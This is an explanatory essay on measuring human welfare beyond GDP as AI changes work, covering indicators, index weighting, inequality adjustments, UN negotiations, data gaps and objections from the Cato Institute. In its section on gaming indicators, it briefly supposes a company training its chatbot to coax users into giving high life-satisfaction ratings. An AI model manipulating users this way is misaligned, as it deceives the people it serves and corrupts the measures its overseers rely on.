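Low birthweight and child growth measure some of the same things as the bones of early farmers, and like those bones, they can look worse when care improves. Doctors who save more fragile pregnancies will deliver more small babies, just as a community that keeps more sick children alive will bury more adults with damaged teeth. Birthweight and child growth are more useful indicators in poor countries, where losing work to AI could leave families short of food. In rich countries, most office workers who lost a tenth of their income would still feed their children well enough to grow normally.

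Measures of time use, life satisfaction and loneliness are most useful when people have more to spend but lose something that has no price. None is enough alone. The translator who spends pleasant days with an AI companion while her friendships lapse would probably say that she wasn't lonely yesterday and was fairly satisfied with her life. Only a record of whom she spent time with would show that she no longer saw her friends. The UN group wants better measures of social cohesion, which it says involves more than loneliness.

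### Separating AI's effects from other causes

Most of these indicators also respond to recessions, epidemics and politics. The usual way to isolate AI's effect is to compare people it affects strongly with similar people it affects less. Suppose life satisfaction falls from 7.0 to 6.5 among workers in exposed jobs and from 7.0 to 6.8 among other workers. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, AI caused 0.3 points of the 0.5-point fall.

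The comparison is misleading if AI also affects the second group. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than without AI, while pay in other occupations is 33.6% higher because AI makes that work more valuable. Comparing the two groups would suggest a loss of about 45 percentage points, nearly four times the actual loss. If AI instead pushed many office workers into other jobs and lowered pay there, the comparison would understate the loss.

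Some effects have no comparison group. If AI-generated propaganda changes a whole country's politics, everyone there is affected, so researchers can only compare countries or look at trends over time, which is much weaker evidence. They will at least need figures from before the change. England had no such figures for its large towns when officials began to register deaths.

A government can support people whose incomes have fallen without knowing whether AI or a recession caused the fall. The cause matters more when the government must decide whether to restrict a use of AI, or judge whether a lost occupation is likely to come back.

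### Why weights matter

Ten indicators will rarely all move in the same direction, so anyone who wants an overall verdict has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose income rises by 20%, health gets 5% worse and social ties become 10% weaker. If all three have the same weight, the overall change is a gain:

(20 − 5 − 10) ÷ 3 ≈ +1.7%

With a weight of 20% on income and 40% on each of the others, it is a loss:

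0.2 × 20 − 0.4 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −2%

If health and social ties always have equal weights, the index falls whenever income's weight is below about 27%.

Even the choice of units can reverse the result. Suppose the 10% fall in social ties comes from a rise in the share of lonely people from 20% to 22%. The same change lowers the share who are not lonely from 80% to 78%, a fall of only 2.5%. With the same weights of 20, 40 and 40, using this figure turns the loss of 2% into a gain of 1%.

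Adding up the parts also implies that enough income can make up for any other loss. Suppose income triples while health and social ties both fall by half. An equally weighted average rises by 33%. If statisticians instead multiply the three numbers and take the cube root, the index falls by 9%:

(3 × 0.5 × 0.5)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91

The Club of Rome's *Moving beyond GDP is no longer a rhetorical ambition* criticises simple averages because they can hide serious weaknesses. This matters more for AI-driven growth than for ordinary growth, since income could rise very fast while another indicator collapsed.

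The UN group describes several ways to choose weights. Statisticians can derive them from patterns in the data, but how closely two indicators move together is a poor guide to how much either matters to people. The Human Development Index, an older UN measure, gives equal weight to income, health and education, which is easy to explain but arbitrary. Panels of experts or citizens can set the weights openly, though the result depends on who takes part and on the wording of the questions.

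The remaining option is to use people's own preferences. The economist Fleurbaey, who advised the UN group, recommends this for several kinds of index in *On dashboards and indicators* (2026). One of these is equivalent income, which is a person's income minus what they would give up to have good health and whatever else they lack. If a man with an income of 50,000 a year would give up 10,000 of it to be cured of a chronic illness, his equivalent income is 40,000. If AI raises his income to 60,000 but he loses friendships because of it, and he would pay another 15,000 to have them back, his equivalent income falls to 35,000.

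Blanchet and Fleurbaey argue that equivalent income has fairly strong ethical support and fits well with the national accounts. It also avoids the problem with units by expressing everything in money. But it is hard to find out what people would pay for friendship, and someone has to decide what counts as good health. Blanchet and Fleurbaey are much less hopeful about an overall measure of sustainability, which would require forecasts far beyond what statistical offices normally produce.

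An index also needs a rule for weighing some people's gains against other people's losses. Fleurbaey suggests calculating the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution:

W = (average of u^(1−ρ))^(1/(1−ρ))

Here u is each person's well-being, which can be their equivalent income, and ρ sets how much extra weight the index gives to people who are badly off. When ρ is 1, W is the geometric mean. In the earlier example, nine people go from 10 to 9 and the tenth goes from 30 to 79, so whether W rises or falls depends on ρ.

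| ρ | W before | W after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no special concern for the badly off) | 12.0 | 16.0 | +33% |
| 1 | 11.2 | 11.2 | About the same |
| 2 | 10.7 | 9.9 | −8% |

### One number or many

The UN group could not agree on a headline number, so it offers two illustrative ones. One adjusts household disposable income for inequality, much as Kandasamy's index adjusts GDP. The other makes the same adjustment, then reduces the result if a country falls short of a benchmark in health, environmental quality or other areas.

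The second illustration could give a late warning. If the index subtracts something only when health is below the benchmark, a country that starts well above the benchmark could lose years of healthy life before the index subtracted anything. Subtracting for any fall from the country's own past level would avoid this delay.

The case for a single number is mostly practical. Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed published reactions to the report and found that several writers attribute GDP's influence to its simplicity and fear that policymakers will keep using it unless something equally clear replaces it. Others worry that combining poverty, inequality and health into one figure would defeat the purpose. Both concerns are justified. A minister can nearly always find some improvement among 31 indicators. But if income booms while early deaths rise, a single index may show only a small gain, and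 the minister may not notice the deaths.

Fleurbaey would publish both a dashboard (a table of separate indicators) and indexes that combine them, with one index for each major view of justice. He argues that anyone who uses a dashboard to make consistent decisions is already weighting the indicators, even if only in their head. The dashboard is still needed because when an index falls, people will want to know which part of it fell.

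Under his proposal, such indices could give opposite results for the effects of AI. He describes a simple libertarian index that treats market income as fully deserved and divides each person's income after taxes and benefits by their income before them. In the earlier example, workers' pay falls from 60 to 55.4 while capital income rises from 40 to 76.6. Suppose a tax of 4.6 on capital income restores workers' income to 60 and leaves the owners with 72. The workers' ratio is then 60 ÷ 55.4 ≈ 1.08, and the owners' ratio is 72 ÷ 76.6 ≈ 0.94. By this index the owners are worse off than the workers, although their income has nearly doubled. An egalitarian index would rank the owners as better off.

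Publishing several indices would at least make clear when a judgment about welfare depended on values rather than facts. If every reasonable index fell while GDP rose, a government would find it very hard to deny that something had gone wrong.

### The talks between governments

UN members began formal talks on the report in May 2026. The United Nations (2026) received more than 160 submissions over the summer and in September sent governments a paper summarising the options. The process seems to be heading mostly towards a short list of comparable indicators that each country can adapt. Participants still disagree on whether to have no headline number, a few, or a single index.

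On 10 November, Spain and Malaysia, which now lead the talks, released a plan for further discussions and then negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. When the talks began, the United Nations University warned that they could take years.

Governments can start now, and the expert group wants each of them to set up its own version of the list by 2027. Mexico has already matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own data, and the United Kingdom tracks 59 well-being indicators. Many poorer countries lack the staff and surveys to do this. For example, only 26% of countries have data on whether people feel safe walking alone after dark.

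### What the list lacks for an AI transition

None of the 31 indicators measures how much control people have over their own lives. An AI system could set a courier's routes, breaks and pay so that he earned as much as before but had no say over his day. Another system could refuse someone a loan or a benefit without any person being able to explain why. The World Values Survey, which already supplies the UN's figures on trust, also asks people how much freedom of choice and control they have. Governments could add this question to their own surveys, along with one about whether people can get a human to reconsider a decision. Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025) argue more generally for measuring directly what people are able to do and be, which would include this kind of control.

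Dependence on AI is also missing. It harms people when the system fails or its owner raises the price, but not in itself, since people depend on electricity without being worse off for it. The best way to measure dependence is to test people without AI from time to time, as researchers did with the Polish doctors and the Turkish students. The UN indicator for reading and mathematics could do this, but only if pupils take the tests without AI. Hospitals and power companies could also report how well they would run if their AI systems stopped for a day.

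Political influence is harder to measure. The list includes confidence in the civil service and satisfaction with public services, but both could rise under a government that used AI to run excellent clinics while ignoring its citizens' views. Researchers could instead check whether new laws follow the wishes of people on middle incomes when richer people want something else. They could also track the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages, as a sign of how much the state still needs its workers, though that share would also fall if voters had succeeded in taxing the owners of AI.

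The most urgent gap is the lack of timely data by occupation and age. The UN group wants countries to break down their figures by age, sex, income, region, ethnicity and several other characteristics, but doesn't mention occupation. A national average would have hidden the ruin of the handloom weavers, and would also hide the 13% fall in employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI.

General surveys are usually too small to fill this gap. A survey of 1,000 adults might include 60 people aged 22 to 25, of whom perhaps 20 work in highly exposed jobs. If life satisfaction varies by about 2 points from person to person, the average for those 20 has a margin of error of

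1.96 × 2 ÷ √20 ≈ 0.9 points

That is more than twice as large as the fall in average American life satisfaction between 2014 and 2024. Payroll records cover millions of people and could show changes in jobs and pay within a month or two. To track health, officials could link death records to people's last occupation, with strict rules to protect privacy. Measuring how people feel would require larger surveys.

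### Adaptation and changing standards

People can get used to bad conditions, which makes their reports of their own welfare look less reliable. Suppose a designer rates her life at 7 before AI ends her career, at 5 the year after and at 7 again three years later. If welfare is how she feels, she may have recovered, though the bad years still count as a loss. If welfare is getting what she wants, it matters whether she still misses her work or has only stopped hoping for it. If using her skills is good for her in itself, she has suffered a lasting loss that the final 7 doesn't show.

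Following the same people over time would at least reveal the bad years that a survey three years later would miss. Measures that don't depend on people's judgement provide a further check, because adaptation can't hide a rise in early deaths. But surveys can do little to correct for adaptation across generations, because children who grow up with little control over their lives may not know that their parents had more.

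People's standards can also rise. Fleurbaey describes research by the economists Claudia Senik and Alberto Prati on how people rate their own past. Suppose someone rates her life a 7 in both 2010 and 2020, but in 2020 says that her life in 2010 was a 6. The ratings she gave at the time show no change, even though she thinks her life has improved. Senik and Prati found that this pattern was widespread. When they added up the improvements Americans reported, the resulting measure of life satisfaction rose over time much as GDP did.

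If they are right, the recent decline in American life satisfaction may overstate how much worse people's lives have become. But memories can be biased too. People may rate the past too low because they assume that life gets better, or because they forget how much they used to enjoy it. Surveys could partly check for changing standards by asking people every year to rate the same imaginary life. If its average rating fell from 6 to 5, people would have become harder to please.

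The same problem could hide harm caused by AI. If people came to expect less from work and friendship, their ratings could hold steady while both got worse.

### Gaming the indicators

Officials and companies judged by an indicator have a reason to improve the number without improving anything else. A school can drill pupils for the test, and a hospital can round a baby's weight up past the 2,500-gram limit for low birthweight. AI adds new ways to do this. A company judged on its users' life satisfaction could train its chatbot to coax them into giving high ratings.

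The risk that governments will manipulate welfare indicators is a reason to use them carefully, but not to prefer GDP, which governments can also manipulate. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that defends GDP, acknowledges that authoritarian governments have a strong incentive to manipulate it. Independent statistical offices make cheating harder, as does using several measures from different sources. An official who can influence a satisfaction survey will find it harder to change death records, payroll data and time diaries as well. The UN group also wants universities and campaigners to publish their own analyses, because governments may have conflicts of interest.

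### Does GDP already track what matters?

The Cato Institute objects more seriously that extra indicators add little because GDP per person already correlates with most of what people care about. Richer countries have longer lives, fewer infant deaths, more education, more leisure and higher life satisfaction. The pattern also holds within countries. European regions with higher GDP per person had higher life expectancy between 2008 and 2019, and richer American metropolitan areas have more plentiful jobs and fewer single-parent households. The Cato Institute also cites Trammell and Jones's estimate as evidence that GDP understates progress.

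These correlations are real, and they are a good reason not to abandon growth. But they mostly compare rich places with poor ones, which doesn't show whether a particular decade of growth made people better off. Countries differ so much that GDP can rank them well without reflecting a decline within one of them. The UN group points out that healthy life expectancy in Northern America stopped rising in the early 2010s and began to fall even before the pandemic, while GDP per person kept growing.

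Costanza (2014) describes a longer divergence between GDP and the Genuine Progress Indicator, which subtracts environmental and social costs from the benefits of growth. The two rose together from 1950 until about 1978, then separated. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the divergence depends on which costs the indicator includes and how it prices them. Costanza adds that life satisfaction is closely correlated with the indicator but not with GDP per person. This conflicts with Stevenson and Wolfers, who found a strong link between life satisfaction and GDP per person.

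The better reply to Cato is that past correlations may not hold if the way people earn their living changes. In the countries behind those correlations, most people share in growth through their pay, and governments can tax that pay to fund hospitals and schools. If the labour share falls from 60% to 45% within a few years, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP could keep rising after the pay that linked it to health and satisfaction stopped rising.
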